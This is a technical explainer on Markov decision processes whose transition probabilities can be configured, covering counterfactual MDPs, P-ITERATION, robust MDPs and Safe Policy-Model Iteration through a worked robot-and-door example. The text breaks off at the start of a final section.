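# Planning in Markov decision processes whose transition probabilities can be changed

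## Markov decision processes and what it means to change one

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in a series of steps and whose actions have uncertain effects. Richard Bellman introduced it in 1957, and researchers in operations research, control theory, economics and artificial intelligence have used it since. The core of the model is a table that gives, for every situation and action, the probability of each situation that may come next. Ordinary planning takes this table as fixed and searches for the best behaviour under it.

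Some later frameworks allow the transition probabilities to be chosen. In some of these, the agent chooses them along with its behaviour, as a driver chooses tyres as well as a route. In others, the choice is made by a real or imagined opponent, or by a designer with separate goals. These differences are easy to miss in the notation, since many of the frameworks only add a "max" or "min" in front of the same formula.

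### States, policies and values

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model P, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. At each step the agent observes the current state s, takes an action a, receives the reward r(s,a), and moves to state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). The next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov assumption), and the transition probabilities are the same at every step.

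P covers everything that may happen during a step, including events outside the agent's control. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives the example of an office robot that fetches mail. New mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, wherever the robot is, and the transition probabilities for "move clockwise" include this chance. A world that changes by itself in a way the planner can predict is therefore still an ordinary MDP.

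A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Its value in a state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, which keeps the infinite sum finite. In economic terms, a reward earned sooner is worth more because one can invest it. Boutilier and colleagues also give a mechanical interpretation, in which the process breaks down with probability 1−γ at every step and the value is the total reward the agent can expect before the breakdown. With γ = 0.9, the robot has a one-in-ten chance of failing at each step and lasts ten steps on average.

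For a policy that depends only on the current state, the value has a closed form. The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, so V^π = r^π + γP^π V^π. Solving for V^π gives

V^π = (I − γP^π)^(-1) r^π.

Here V^π is the list of values, one per state, and r^π is the list of expected immediate rewards under the policy. P^π is a square matrix whose entry in row s and column s' is the probability of moving from s to s' when π chooses the action, and I is the identity matrix. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) obtains the inverse as the sum of the series I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, where the term γ^t(P^π)^t holds the discounted probabilities of being in each state after t steps. The entry of the inverse in row s and column s' is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to s' by an agent that starts in s.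 If the rewards depend only on state and action, a change to P affects the value of a given policy only by changing these expected discounted visits.

To find the best policy one solves the Bellman optimality equation,

V*(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V*(s') ], for every state s.

V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s, max_a picks the best action, and the sum is the expected value of the next state. Grand-Clément proves that the equation has exactly one solution, and that taking a maximising action in every state gives a policy that is best from every starting state. Policies that remember the past or act at random can do no better. A simple way to solve the equation is to guess the values, put the guess into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below one per cent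 of its original size after 44 rounds. The running time of the best-known methods grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, but several of the problems that arise when P can be chosen are far harder.

### A robot and a door

In *What If the World Were Different?* (2018), Silva, Melo and Veloso introduced a small navigation problem to show what changing the transition model can do. A robot moves on a two-by-two grid, starting in the top left cell, A. B is to the right of A, C is below B, and the goal, G, is below A. A door separates A from G. The robot can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Every action has a reward of −1, except staying in G, which has a reward of 0.

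The number θ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the door is open. A robot that pushes down from A gets through with probability θ and otherwise remains in A, and the same holds for pushing up from G:

P_θ(G|A, down) = P_θ(A|G, up) = θ, and P_θ(A|A, down) = P_θ(G|G, up) = 1 − θ.

All other moves succeed with certainty. Each value of θ is a configuration, a setting of the world's adjustable features, and determines one transition model P_θ.

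Working backwards from the goal gives the values. In G the robot stays for free, so V*(G) = 0. From C it needs one step, so V*(C) = −1. From B it needs two, so V*(B) = −1 − γ = −1.9, whatever the door does. In A only two actions make sense. Going right leads to the long way round and is worth −1 + γV*(B) = −1 − γ − γ² = −2.71. Going down means pushing at the door until it yields. If x is the value of that plan, then x = −1 + γ[(1−θ)x + θ·0], and so x = −1/(1 − γ(1−θ)). The robot takes the better of the two:

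V(θ) = max{ −1 − γ − γ², −1/(1 − γ(1−θ)) }.

| Door open to degree θ | Value of pushing at the door | Value of going round | Best choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −2.71 | go round |
| 0.2 | −3.57 | −2.71 | go round |
| 0.3 | −2.70 | −2.71 | push, by a hair |
| 0.5 | −1.82 | −2.71 | push |
| 1 | −1 | −2.71 | push |

The optimal value stays at −2.71 until θ reaches about 0.299 and then climbs to −1. *A Theoretical and Algorithmic Analysis of Configurable MDPs* (Silva, Farina and colleagues, 2019) explains that such flat stretches occur wherever the optimal policy uses only actions that the change to the world does not affect. Opening the door a little doesn't help if the robot's best route is still to walk round. Even opening it fully doesn't help if the robot keeps its old policy, which never uses the door. The whole gain of 1.71 comes from changing the world and the policy together,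 so a planner who judged each configuration by the robot's current policy would see no reason to open the door.

### Moving in the world, doubting the model, altering it

The robot's future can depend on the door in three ways. In the first, the robot acts within a given transition model. Pushing down may or may not change the robot's position, but it leaves θ unchanged. Lu, Hassibi and colleagues (2025) stress in *Learn to Change the World* that every action in an ordinary MDP is of this kind, moving the agent between states without changing the transition probabilities.

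The robot may also be unsure which transition model is true. The door has a definite θ, but nobody has measured it well. This is usual in practice, because planners estimate probabilities from limited data or derive them from simplified theories. A common way to express this uncertainty is an interval MDP, which replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper bound. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) use interval MDPs in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*.

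Finally, someone may be able to change the model. For example, when a person opens the door, a different P_θ governs the robot's moves from then on. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018) distinguishes this ability from uncertainty and from drift, in which the probabilities change over time but nobody controls how.

Doubt and control are easy to confuse because both involve a set of transition models, here written 𝒫. Let J(π,P) stand for the expected value of policy π under model P, averaged over the possible starting states; for the robot, which always starts in A, it is simply the value of A. If the agent can choose the model, the problem is

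max over π, max over P in 𝒫, of J(π,P).

If the agent is unsure of the model and wants a guarantee, the problem is

max over π, min over P in 𝒫, of J(π,P).

The second form defines a robust MDP, in which 𝒫 is called the "uncertainty set" and an imagined player, nature, picks the model in 𝒫 that is worst for the agent's policy. Suppose that θ may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A robot that can set θ chooses 1, opens the door and obtains −1. A robot that doesn't know θ and plans for the worst must allow for a locked door, where pushing has a value of −10, so it goes round and obtains −2.71. If the range narrows to between 0.5 and 1, the second robot switches to the door, with a guaranteed value of −1.82. The first robot still obtains −1, since it would choose θ = 1 in either case. In general, removing models from 𝒫 can raise the value guaranteed to an agent that plans for the worst and never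 lowers it, while an agent that chooses the model can only lose value or stay the same.

The distinction between acting in a world and changing it is less clear. One could give the robot an ordinary action "open the door" and record the door's position in the state, which gives a standard MDP with eight states instead of four. Silva and colleagues considered this and rejected it for two reasons. The first is that their robot cannot open doors, so the action would not be its own. This reason is not very strong, because the robot can ask a person to open the door, and asking is an action. The second reason is computational, and it is stronger. For a change to last, the state must record it, so each door that is either open or shut doubles the number of states. A corridor of two rows and twenty columns has 40 cells, and with ten such doors the model needs 40,960 states. If doors can be open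 to any degree, the state space becomes continuous. Choosing the configuration separately, once before the robot sets out, avoids this growth but rules out changes along the way.

The term "counterfactual MDP" has two meanings. *Counterfactual MDPs* (Silva, 2020) uses it for a planning problem in which the agent asks what it could achieve if the world were different and whether the change is worth its cost. Lally and colleagues use it for a model built from one recorded run, which gives the probabilities of what would have happened in that run if the actions had been different.

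### Five questions to put to each framework

These problems differ first in who chooses the transition probabilities P. The choice may belong to the agent, nature, or an outside party, such as a supermarket manager whose placement of products shapes the paths that customers take. The probabilities may also shift without anyone choosing them, because other people react to the agent's policy.

The choice of P also depends on the aim of whoever picks it, who may want the agent's reward to be high, want it to be low, or pursue something else. The manager in Metelli and colleagues' example arranges the shop to please the customers. A manager with the same powers who wanted to keep them in the aisles longer would choose a different P.

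These problems also differ in when the transition probabilities can change. In the problem that Silva and colleagues study, the configuration can change only before planning and stays fixed while the robot acts. Lu and colleagues divide time into episodes and let the agent replace the transition model at the start of each one, so an early change can prepare for a later one. In a robust MDP, nature chooses the transition probabilities in response to a policy the agent has already fixed.

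If there is no configuration cost for changing θ, the robot's problem is trivial, because the best choice is to open the door completely. With a configuration cost, the flat stretch matters, since the first 30 per cent of opening would add to the cost without any benefit.

The transition probabilities of different states can also be linked. The door, for example, has a single θ that governs both the passage from A to G and the passage from G to A. Much of the literature on robust MDPs uses rectangular sets, in which the probabilities for each state, or for each state-action pair, are chosen independently of the others. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the version for pairs as protection against an adversary who picks the worst probabilities for every pair separately. Such an adversary could make the door let the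 robot out of G but never in. This would not matter in the small example, because a robot in G has no reason to leave, but a robot that had to carry parcels back and forth would be planning for a door that cannot exist. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) criticises rectangular sets as too conservative for this reason, and replaces them with a model in which a few underlying factors drive all the transition probabilities.

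Rectangular sets remain popular because the Bellman equation for state s contains only the probabilities of leaving s. If those probabilities can be chosen independently of those for other states, one can find the best or worst of them separately for each state, and the repeated-substitution method still works. A shared door links the equations for A and G, so a choice of θ that suits one state may harm another.

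## Choosing a better world and paying for it: counterfactual MDPs

Silva and colleagues begin with a mobile robot that cannot open doors. A user asks it to pick up a package from the user's office. The robot's docking station is on the other side of a shut door, so the robot has to travel to the end of a long corridor and back. The user would gladly open the door to speed up the errand, but doesn't know where the robot is and so has no reason to open it. Silva and colleagues propose that the robot work out which change to the world would help it most, compare the benefit with the trouble of making the change, and then ask for it.

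Before 2018, some robots could already ask people to perform actions the robot could not, or to rescue it after a failure. The new step in 2018 was to treat this help as a change in the transition probabilities, so that a planner could compare many possible changes. The aim, to make better plans possible, was also unusual. In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) survey similar ideas in classical planning, where the effects of actions are certain and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Most of the work they found on changing the available actions tries to make an unsolvable task solvable. Some tries to make a given plan optimal or to restrict what an agent can do. They found no classical planning work that changes the actions to allow better plans, such as adding a road to shorten a truck's deliveries, but they say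 researchers have studied this in MDPs.

### Value minus price

The problem is to find the configuration θ, from a set Θ of possible configurations, that maximises

F(θ) = J(θ) − C(θ).

J(θ) is the value of the best policy in world θ, the maximum of J(π,P_θ) over all policies π. C(θ) is the configuration cost of moving the world from its original configuration θ₀ to θ. Silva later named this problem the counterfactual MDP. The policy does not appear in the formula because J(θ) is the value the agent gets if it plans again for world θ.

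The subtraction only makes sense if the penalty for the change and the rewards are in the same units. In the door example, each move has a reward of −1, so a penalty of 1.6 means the person's effort counts as much as 1.6 immediate moves by the robot. Somebody has to choose that conversion, since the theory doesn't specify it. A change that isn't worth making for one errand may be worth making for four similar errands if the door stays where the person leaves it, because the penalty is then spread over all four.

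Other authors treat the cost of changing the world differently. Metelli and colleagues, who worked independently on a similar problem, assign it no cost. Lu and colleagues set a fixed budget and assume that the cost of a change grows exponentially with its size. An agent with a budget gains nothing by leaving part of it unused, whereas an agent that maximises J − C may decide that no change to the original world is worth its cost.

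### The door at different prices

Suppose that opening the door to degree θ costs cθ. While the robot pushes at the door, its net value is

F(θ) = −1/(0.1 + 0.9θ) − cθ.

The slope of the first term is 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9θ)². It falls from about 6.6 at θ = 0.3, where pushing first becomes worthwhile, to 0.9 when the door is fully open, so each further bit of opening gains less. If c is at most 0.9, the slope never drops below c, and the best choice is to open the door fully. If c is higher, the best opening on this part of the curve is where the slope equals c, at θ = (√(0.9/c) − 0.1)/0.9. This opening is best overall only if the objective there is at least −2.71, the value of leaving the door shut and going round.

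| Price c of full opening | Best θ | Value J | Price paid | Net value F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.90 | −1.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 | −1.15 | 1.02 | −2.18 |
| 1.6 | 0.72 | −1.33 | 1.16 | −2.49 |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | −1.45 | 1.24 | −2.69 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −2.71 | 0 | −2.71 |

As the price c rises, the best opening shrinks gradually to about 0.65, then jumps to zero at c ≈ 1.92. No value of c makes it best to open the door by a tenth or a fifth, since both lie on the flat stretch. A planner that considered only "open" and "shut" would choose badly for some values of c. Full opening gains 1.71, so at c = 1.8 this planner would leave the door shut, although opening it to 0.67 gives a net value of −2.63.

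The jump occurs because F has two peaks. At c = 1.6, they are −2.71 at θ = 0 and −2.49 at θ = 0.72. Between them F falls to −3.19, at the point where the door is open just far enough for pushing to be as good as going the long way round. A search that only moves uphill cannot get from one peak to the other.

### P-ITERATION

With one door it is easy to plot F and read off the highest point. With twenty doors this is impractical, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case exactly. Silva and colleagues therefore use a local search, which they call P-ITERATION:

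1. Record the original configuration θ₀ and its net value as the best so far.
2. Choose a random configuration θ in Θ.
3. Solve the MDP with transition model P_θ to obtain an optimal policy π and its values v.
4. Hold π fixed, compute the gradient of J at θ, and subtract the gradient of C. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each adjustable setting.
5. Move θ a small distance along the result. If this takes θ outside Θ, for example by opening a door to 1.1, project it back into Θ.
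6. Return to step 3 until θ almost stops moving, then compare its net value with the best so far.
7. Restart from step 2 a set number of times and return the best configuration found.

Since the original world is the first candidate, the algorithm never recommends a change that is worse than no change at all.

Step 4 contains the main idea. For a fixed policy, v = r + γPv, with P short for the earlier P^π. If θ changes slightly and the rewards stay the same, both P and v change, and differentiating both sides gives ∇v = γ(∇P)v + γP∇v. Collecting the terms in ∇v gives

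∇v = γ(I − γP)^(-1) (∇P) v.

For each state, the product (∇P)v gives the immediate effect of the change, which is how much it raises or lowers the expected value of the next state. The inverse matrix weights these effects by the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Averaging ∇v over the starting states gives the gradient of J.

For a setting that moves probability from one outcome z to another outcome y after action a in state x, Silva and colleagues (2019) reduce this to a product of simple factors:

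∂J/∂θ = γ × (expected discounted visits to x) × π(a|x) × (v(y) − v(z)).

A change is therefore worth most in a state the agent visits often, after an action it takes, and between outcomes that differ a lot in value. With the door half open (θ = 0.5), the robot pushes, and its expected discounted number of visits to A is 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82. Getting through instead of staying in A raises the value from −1.82 to 0, so the gradient is 0.9 × 1.82 × 1 × 1.82 ≈ 2.98. Subtracting the price c = 1.6 leaves a net slope of about 1.38. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves from 0.5 to 0.64, 0.68 and 0.70, and settles at 0.72.

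The formula holds the policy fixed, even though the optimal policy depends on θ. Silva and colleagues presented it in 2018 as an approximation, because a small change in θ usually leaves the same policy optimal. In 2019 they proved that the gradient is exact wherever the same policy stays optimal under small changes in θ.

Starting at θ = 0.2 gives a different result. The robot goes round and never pushes, so π(down|A) and the gradient of J are both zero, and only the penalty on θ affects the update. The first step reduces θ from 0.2 to 0.04. The second would take it below zero, so the projection sets it to zero. The run ends with the door shut and a net value of −2.71, although −2.49 was achievable.

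Random restarts address this problem. If the starting points are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, about 30 per cent of them lead to the shut door, and the chance that five in a row do so is about 0.2 per cent. Restarts become less reliable with more doors. If the best plan needed ten doors, and each would end up shut if it started below 0.3, only about 3 per cent of random starts would have all ten open far enough.

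The user of the algorithm must also decide how θ enters the transition probabilities. In the door example each θ is itself a probability, which is easy to interpret but requires the projection in step 5. The 2019 paper describes an alternative, the softmax, which gives each possible next state a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The scores can be any numbers, so the projection is unnecessary, but no finite score makes a probability exactly 0 or 1, so a door could never be completely open. A third option is to write several complete transition models and let θ determine how they are mixed. This works well for a change that affects many states at once, such as a different engine setting in a racing car, but ten doors that can each be open or shut would need 1,024 complete models instead of ten numbers.

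### Corridors, mazes and taxis

Silva and colleagues first tested P-ITERATION on three kinds of navigation problem. In all of them, they used 50 random restarts and averaged the results over 30 runs with different random seeds. The robot was equally likely to start in any state.

In these experiments, the penalty for opening a door hardly depended on how far it was opened. It was zero for a shut door and about 1/|X| for a door more than a few per cent open, where |X| is the number of states. This came to 0.25 in the two-by-two grid and only about 0.002 in the taxi problem, which has around 500 states. The larger problems therefore provide little evidence of how well the method weighs a serious penalty against a benefit.

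The corridors were longer versions of the two-by-two grid, with two rows of N cells separated by a wall that was open only at the far end. Some wall segments could become doors. The table compares the value of the original world with the net value F that the algorithm reached.

| Columns | Original value | F with one door | F with the most doors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5.61 | −3.86 | −3.90 (5 doors) |
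| 20 | −7.54 | −5.85 | −5.92 (10 doors) |
| 50 | −9.00 | −8.12 | −8.23 (25 doors) |

One door brings a large gain in the shorter corridors and a smaller one in the longest, because of discounting. With γ = 0.9, no walk, however long, can have a value below −10, so a robot that starts 40 cells away gains almost nothing from a shortcut at the end of its journey.

The results get slightly worse as the number of doors increases. An extra door can stay shut without penalty, so adding one cannot make the best available world worse, and the decline must come from the search. Silva and colleagues say the algorithm is more likely to stop at a local maximum when there are more settings.

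Those peaks are probably worlds in which useless doors have been left open. In a ten-column corridor where only the door beside the goal is open, a direct calculation gives a value of −3.81 before the charge of 0.05 and −3.86 after it. This matches the single-door result exactly, and the same calculation reproduces the single-door results for 20 and 50 columns. Once that door is open, no other door shortens any route. In the longest corridor, the shortfall with 25 doors is 0.11 and the charge is 0.01 per door, so the loss equals the charge for about eleven useless open doors. This error is likely because the charge is nearly flat around a half-open door. If a random start leaves a useless door half open, closing it slightly doesn't change the robot's value and barely changes the charge. The gradient is therefore practically zero and barely moves the search toward closing the door.

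The mazes were square grids in which each pair of neighbouring rows was joined at only one end, so the robot had to wind back and forth. The other end of each wall could become a door. P-ITERATION improved the six-by-six maze, which had five possible doors, from −7.28 to −3.98, and the fifteen-by-fifteen maze, which had fourteen, from −9.56 to −7.24. Only the doors on the goal's side are useful, because together with the existing gaps they make a straight passage along that edge. Opening just those doors gives −3.98 in the smaller maze and −7.23 in the larger one. P-ITERATION therefore found the best configuration in the smaller maze and came within about 0.01 of it in the larger one, even though the improvement depended on opening several doors together.

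The taxi problem is a standard test in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. A taxi moves through a five-by-five grid with walls, picks up a passenger at one of four marked places and drops the passenger at another. A successful drop-off earns 20 and one in the wrong place loses 10. The value of the original problem was 80.13. With one to five walls turned into possible doors, the net value was 82.66, 83.43, 86.57, 87.04 and 89.88. Each added door raised the net value, by amounts ranging from 0.47 for the fourth to 3.14 for the third.

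Running time grew roughly with the square of the problem's size when there was a single door, and roughly with the cube in the mazes, where the number of doors also grows.

### Random worlds and a cup of water

In the navigation problems, the useful changes are obvious to a person looking at the map. To test problems without such structure, Silva and colleagues generated random MDPs with 5, 10 or 20 states and two to four actions. About a quarter of the state-action pairs earned a reward of 3, and the rest earned nothing. Each MDP had between 2 and 15 adjustable settings, which shifted probability among randomly chosen next states through a softmax. Changing the settings carried no penalty. For each combination of sizes, they generated ten MDPs and ran the algorithm on each with ten seeds.

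The algorithm improved the value by up to roughly 6, where the highest possible value is 30. The gains shrank as the number of states and actions grew, which is to be expected, since a few settings affect a smaller share of what happens in a larger world. The experiment compared the results only with the original world, so it doesn't show how close the algorithm came to the best configuration.

The last test used data from a real robot that had learned to pour water into a cup at one position. The configuration θ was the position of the cup. The robot could decline to pour, for a reward of −5, or attempt it, for a reward of −1 and a further −9 if it failed. From six recorded pouring movements, Silva and colleagues estimated how the probability of success falls as the cup moves away from the learned position. They set the penalty for moving the cup at β times the sum of the distances moved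 along each axis.

Without discounting, an attempt with success probability p is worth −1 − 9(1 − p), which is better than the −5 for declining only if p is above 5/9. If the cup is too far away, the robot does better to decline, and moving the cup slightly closer changes nothing, which is the same difficulty as with the door. Across twelve starting positions of the cup, the average value before any move was −4.57, close to the value of declining.

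| Price β per unit of distance | Average value J after the move |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −2.55 |
| 10 | −3.73 |

When moving the cup carried no penalty, the algorithm put it where success was certain. At higher penalties, it stopped short of that position and accepted some risk of spilling. At β = 10, in two of the twelve cases, it did not move the cup because no position was close enough to be worth the penalty. The values in the table do not include the penalty, so the net benefit at β = 5 and β = 10 is smaller than the improvement over −4.57.

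### Changes that may not turn out as planned

So far the agent gets exactly the world it chooses, but a person asked to open a door may open it halfway or not come at all. Silva saw ignoring this as a weakness of the original model and extended it to what the thesis calls Stochastic Outcomes Counterfactual MDPs. In these, the agent controls the parameters of a probability distribution over configurations instead of the configuration itself. In the simplest form, it picks parameters φ to maximise the average of F(θ) over the configurations θ that may result.

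The uncertainty can change which requests are worth making. Suppose the robot asks for an opening of m, the actual opening is equally likely to be 0.2 more or 0.2 less, and the robot sees the result before it sets out. A request for 0.5 then gives either 0.3 or 0.7, with an average value of −2.04, which is worse than the −1.82 of a door reliably half open. A request for 0.2 gives either a shut door or an opening of 0.4, with an average value of −2.44. This is better than the −2.71 of a door reliably open to 0.2, because the robot uses the door when it is open enough and goes round when it is not. The average also rises if the robot asks for slightly more than 0.2, so a gradient search can make progress from there, which it could not do in the original problem.

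Silva showed that the gradient of the new problem is itself an expectation, so one can estimate it by sampling, and used this to extend P-ITERATION. A standard way to do such sampling is the likelihood-ratio method. If p_φ(θ) is the probability of outcome θ under parameters φ, then

∇_φ E[F(θ)] = E[ F(θ) ∇_φ log p_φ(θ) ].

One draws outcomes at random, computes F for each, and multiplies it by a weight that depends on how a small change in φ would affect the outcome's probability. Suppose the person opens the door fully with probability q and otherwise leaves it shut, and ignore the price. The average value is −1·q − 2.71(1 − q), so its slope in q is 1.71. At q = 0.5, the weight is 2 for an open door and −2 for a shut one, so each sample gives an estimate of the slope of either −2 or 5.42. These average to the correct slope, but each is far from it. The method therefore needs many samples,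 and each new configuration requires solving another MDP.

Engineers who design a machine together with its controller use similar mathematics for a different purpose. *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, 2026) describes methods that keep a probability distribution over designs and improve it with likelihood-ratio gradients. The randomness in these methods is only a way of searching, since the engineer can build whichever design proves best, whereas in Silva's extension it represents uncertainty about what the helper will do.

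P-ITERATION also needs a formula for P_θ and solves a complete MDP at every step. Later methods relax these requirements. *Jointly Learning Environments and Control Policies with Projected Stochastic Gradient Ascent* (2020) adjusts the environment's settings and the policy together, using gradients estimated from simulated runs and a projection that keeps the settings within bounds. It avoids solving for the optimal policy at each step but still needs a differentiable model of the environment.

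Srivastava's method doesn't need a known model. A setting affects the current step and every later one, so the method treats it as two copies, one governing only the current step and the other governing the future. The gradient is then a discounted sum, along the agent's path, of how much changing the first copy would matter while the second stays fixed, plus a term for any change in the policy. If the policy is fixed and the rewards don't depend on the setting, this is the same quantity that P-ITERATION computes with matrices. A neural network learns these sensitivities from observed steps. In a simulated communication network, where the settings were drone positions and the policy routed data packets, the average cost was within about 0.56 per cent of that of a method with full knowledge of the model.

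## Learning the policy and the environment together: configurable MDPs

P-ITERATION solves a complete MDP for every configuration it tries. The algorithm that Metelli and colleagues introduced in 2018 instead keeps one policy and one transition model and improves them together. This suits a driver who adjusts the car while still learning to drive, or a student whose teaching program adapts its questions as the student learns.

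### A set of policies and a set of worlds

A configurable MDP, or Conf-MDP, has the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, but it replaces the single transition model with a set 𝒫 of available models and adds a set Π of policies the agent can follow. Solving it means finding the pair (π,P), with π in Π and P in 𝒫, that gives the highest value J(π,P). The configurator, which chooses P, may be the agent or an outside supervisor, and in both cases its goal is a high reward for the agent. It can choose any model in 𝒫 without penalty.

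The set Π accounts for differences in agents' abilities. The best car for a beginner may differ from the best car for a racing driver, even if they have the same track and the same reward.

Metelli and colleagues consider two kinds of model set. In the unconstrained kind, the configurator can set every transition probability freely. In the parametric kind, the configurator chooses the weights for mixing a short list of extreme models, called vertex models.

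### What a better landing is worth

To compare transition models, one needs to know how good each possible next state is. Metelli and colleagues define

U(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + γV(s'),

the value of taking action a in state s and landing in s'. Averaging U over the next states gives Q(s,a), the value of the action before its outcome is known. The difference U(s,a,s') − Q(s,a) is the model advantage. It measures how much better one landing is than the average landing, just as the ordinary policy advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better one action is than the policy's average action.

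When the robot in the door example pushes at a half-open door, landing in G has the value −1 and staying in A has the value −1 + 0.9 × (−1.82) = −2.64. The average of the two is −1.82, so the model advantage is 0.82 for G and −0.82 for A.

If someone opens the door completely, every push succeeds and gains 0.82 over the old average. Before the change, the expected discounted number of pushes is 1.82, and multiplying the two gives an estimated total gain of 1.49. The true gain is only 0.82, because the robot pushes once when the door is open.

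The general rule has the same form. The exact gain from moving to a new pair (π',P') is the one-step advantage in each state, multiplied by the expected discounted visits to that state under the new pair. Those visits depend on the new policy and model in a complicated way, so an algorithm that has to compare many candidates would like to use the old visits instead. Metelli and colleagues do this and subtract a penalty large enough to cover the error:

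J(π',P') − J(π,P) ≥ g_π + g_P − γ ΔQ D / (2(1−γ)²).

Here g_π is the estimated gain from changing only the policy, and g_P the estimated gain from changing only the model, both computed with the old visits. ΔQ is the gap between the highest and lowest values of Q. D measures how far the new pair lies from the old one:

D = d_π(D_π + D_P) + d_P(D_π + γD_P).

The distance between two probability distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. D_π and D_P are the largest such distances for the policy and the model over all states and actions. The averages d_π and d_P weight each distance by how often the agent currently visits that state or takes that action there, so a large change in a rarely visited state adds less to the penalty.

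Metelli and colleagues call this the decoupled bound because it separates the gain from the policy and the gain from the model. They also derive a tighter bound that doesn't separate them, but it is hard to use in an algorithm because the configurator controls only part of the model, while the agent may control its whole policy.

For the half-open door, suppose the model moves a fraction β of the way to fully open and the policy stays the same. ΔQ is 2.71, and the lower bound on the gain is 1.49β − 19.96β². At β = 1 the bound is about −18.5, too loose to be useful, since the actual gain is 0.82. As β decreases, the penalty term shrinks faster than the gain term, and the bound is highest at β = 0.037, which moves the door from 0.5 to about 0.519. The guaranteed gain there is 0.028, and the actual gain is 0.054.

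### Safe Policy-Model Iteration

The algorithm built on this bound is Safe Policy-Model Iteration (SPMI). It extends a method for learning policies safely in a fixed world, and it repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the values of the current pair, and choose a target policy π̄ and a target model P̄.
2. Compute four candidate pairs of step sizes (α,β), each number between 0 and 1.
3. Evaluate the decoupled bound for each candidate and keep the best.
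4. Replace the policy with απ̄ + (1−α)π and the model with βP̄ + (1−β)P.
5. Stop when neither target offers an estimated gain above a small threshold.

Four candidates are enough because of the shape of the bound. As a function of α and β it is a quadratic surface with no peak in the interior of the square, only a saddle, so the maximum lies on one of the four edges. The candidates are the best points on those edges:

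| Candidate | Policy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| (α₀, 0) | moves part of the way | stays |
| (0, β₀) | stays | moves part of the way |
| (α₁, 1) | moves part of the way | jumps to its target |
| (1, β₁) | jumps to its target | moves part of the way |

The first two step sizes are

α₀ = (1−γ)² g_π / (γ ΔQ d_π D_π) and β₀ = (1−γ)² g_P / (γ² ΔQ d_P D_P).

The other two coefficients, α₁ and β₁, are smaller because moving either the policy or the model all the way to its target uses up part of the permitted distance. The policy coefficient is α₁ = α₀ − ½(d_P/d_π + D_P/D_π), and β₁ has a matching form. When both targets are still far away, a full move incurs a large penalty, so the best candidate is usually one of the first two. SPMI therefore often changes only the policy or only the model, whichever has the larger guaranteed gain at that step.

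The obvious target is the greedy one. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q in every state. An unconstrained greedy model moves to the next state with the highest U after every action, and for a parametric model the greedy target is the vertex with the largest estimated gain. The greedy target can switch back and forth between rounds, so Metelli and colleagues also tried a "persistent" rule, which keeps the previous target whenever it gives a higher bound than the new greedy one.

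No step of SPMI can lower performance. Each step maximises a lower bound on the performance gain, and this bound is zero when no change is made (α = β = 0), so the maximum is never negative. This guarantee matters when learning takes place on real equipment, which a bad intermediate policy could damage.

The guarantee slows progress. With the policy fixed, SPMI would need just under 40 steps to open the door from 0.5 to 1. P-ITERATION would need three gradient steps, with the earlier step size of 0.1 and no penalty for opening the door.

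### Refusing every loss

An algorithm that never accepts a lower expected return cannot reach a better solution if it has to pass through worse ones first. Metelli and colleagues give an example with two vertex models, each of which carries a small risk of a large punishment. Mixing the models makes the punishment more likely. If the punishment is 100, their formula gives an expected return of −3.5 under one model, −3.9 under the other and −11.7 for an even mixture. SPMI started at the second model stays there, because every small step towards the better one lowers the expected return.

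SPMI also gets stuck on the flat stretch in the door example. When the door is open to 0.2 and the robot goes round, g_P and the best available g_π are both zero. Improving the policy and model together doesn't prevent this, because SPMI evaluates each with the other held fixed.

Metelli and colleagues bound how much worse the result can be than the best model. For a given policy, if SPMI stops at a model that no vertex improves on, the best model is better by at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest one-step gain from any vertex in any state and action. With γ = 0.9 this factor is ten, so the bound is often loose.

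### A gradient for the transition model

The policy gradient theorem, a basic result of reinforcement learning, describes how the value changes when one adjusts the parameters of a policy. Metelli and colleagues proved a counterpart for the parameters of a transition model. If n(s) is the expected number of discounted visits to state s, and n(s,a) the expected number of times the agent takes action a there, the two read:

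| Parameters of | Gradient of J |
|---|---|
| the policy | Σ_s n(s) Σ_a ∇π(a given s) Q(s,a) |
| the transition model | Σ_(s,a) n(s,a) Σ_s' ∇P(s' given s,a) U(s,a,s') |

In the first line, the agent should shift probability towards actions with a high Q. In the second, the configurator should shift it towards landings with a high U. (The theorem as printed in 2018 uses visit frequencies that add up to one, and it leaves out the factor 1/(1−γ) that this requires.)

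For the half-open door, the theorem gives a slope of 2.98, the same as P-ITERATION's formula. Multiplying this slope by the remaining half gives the estimated gain of 1.49 from opening the door completely. SPMI therefore chooses its direction as a gradient method does, and uses the bound to set the step length.

### A student and a teacher

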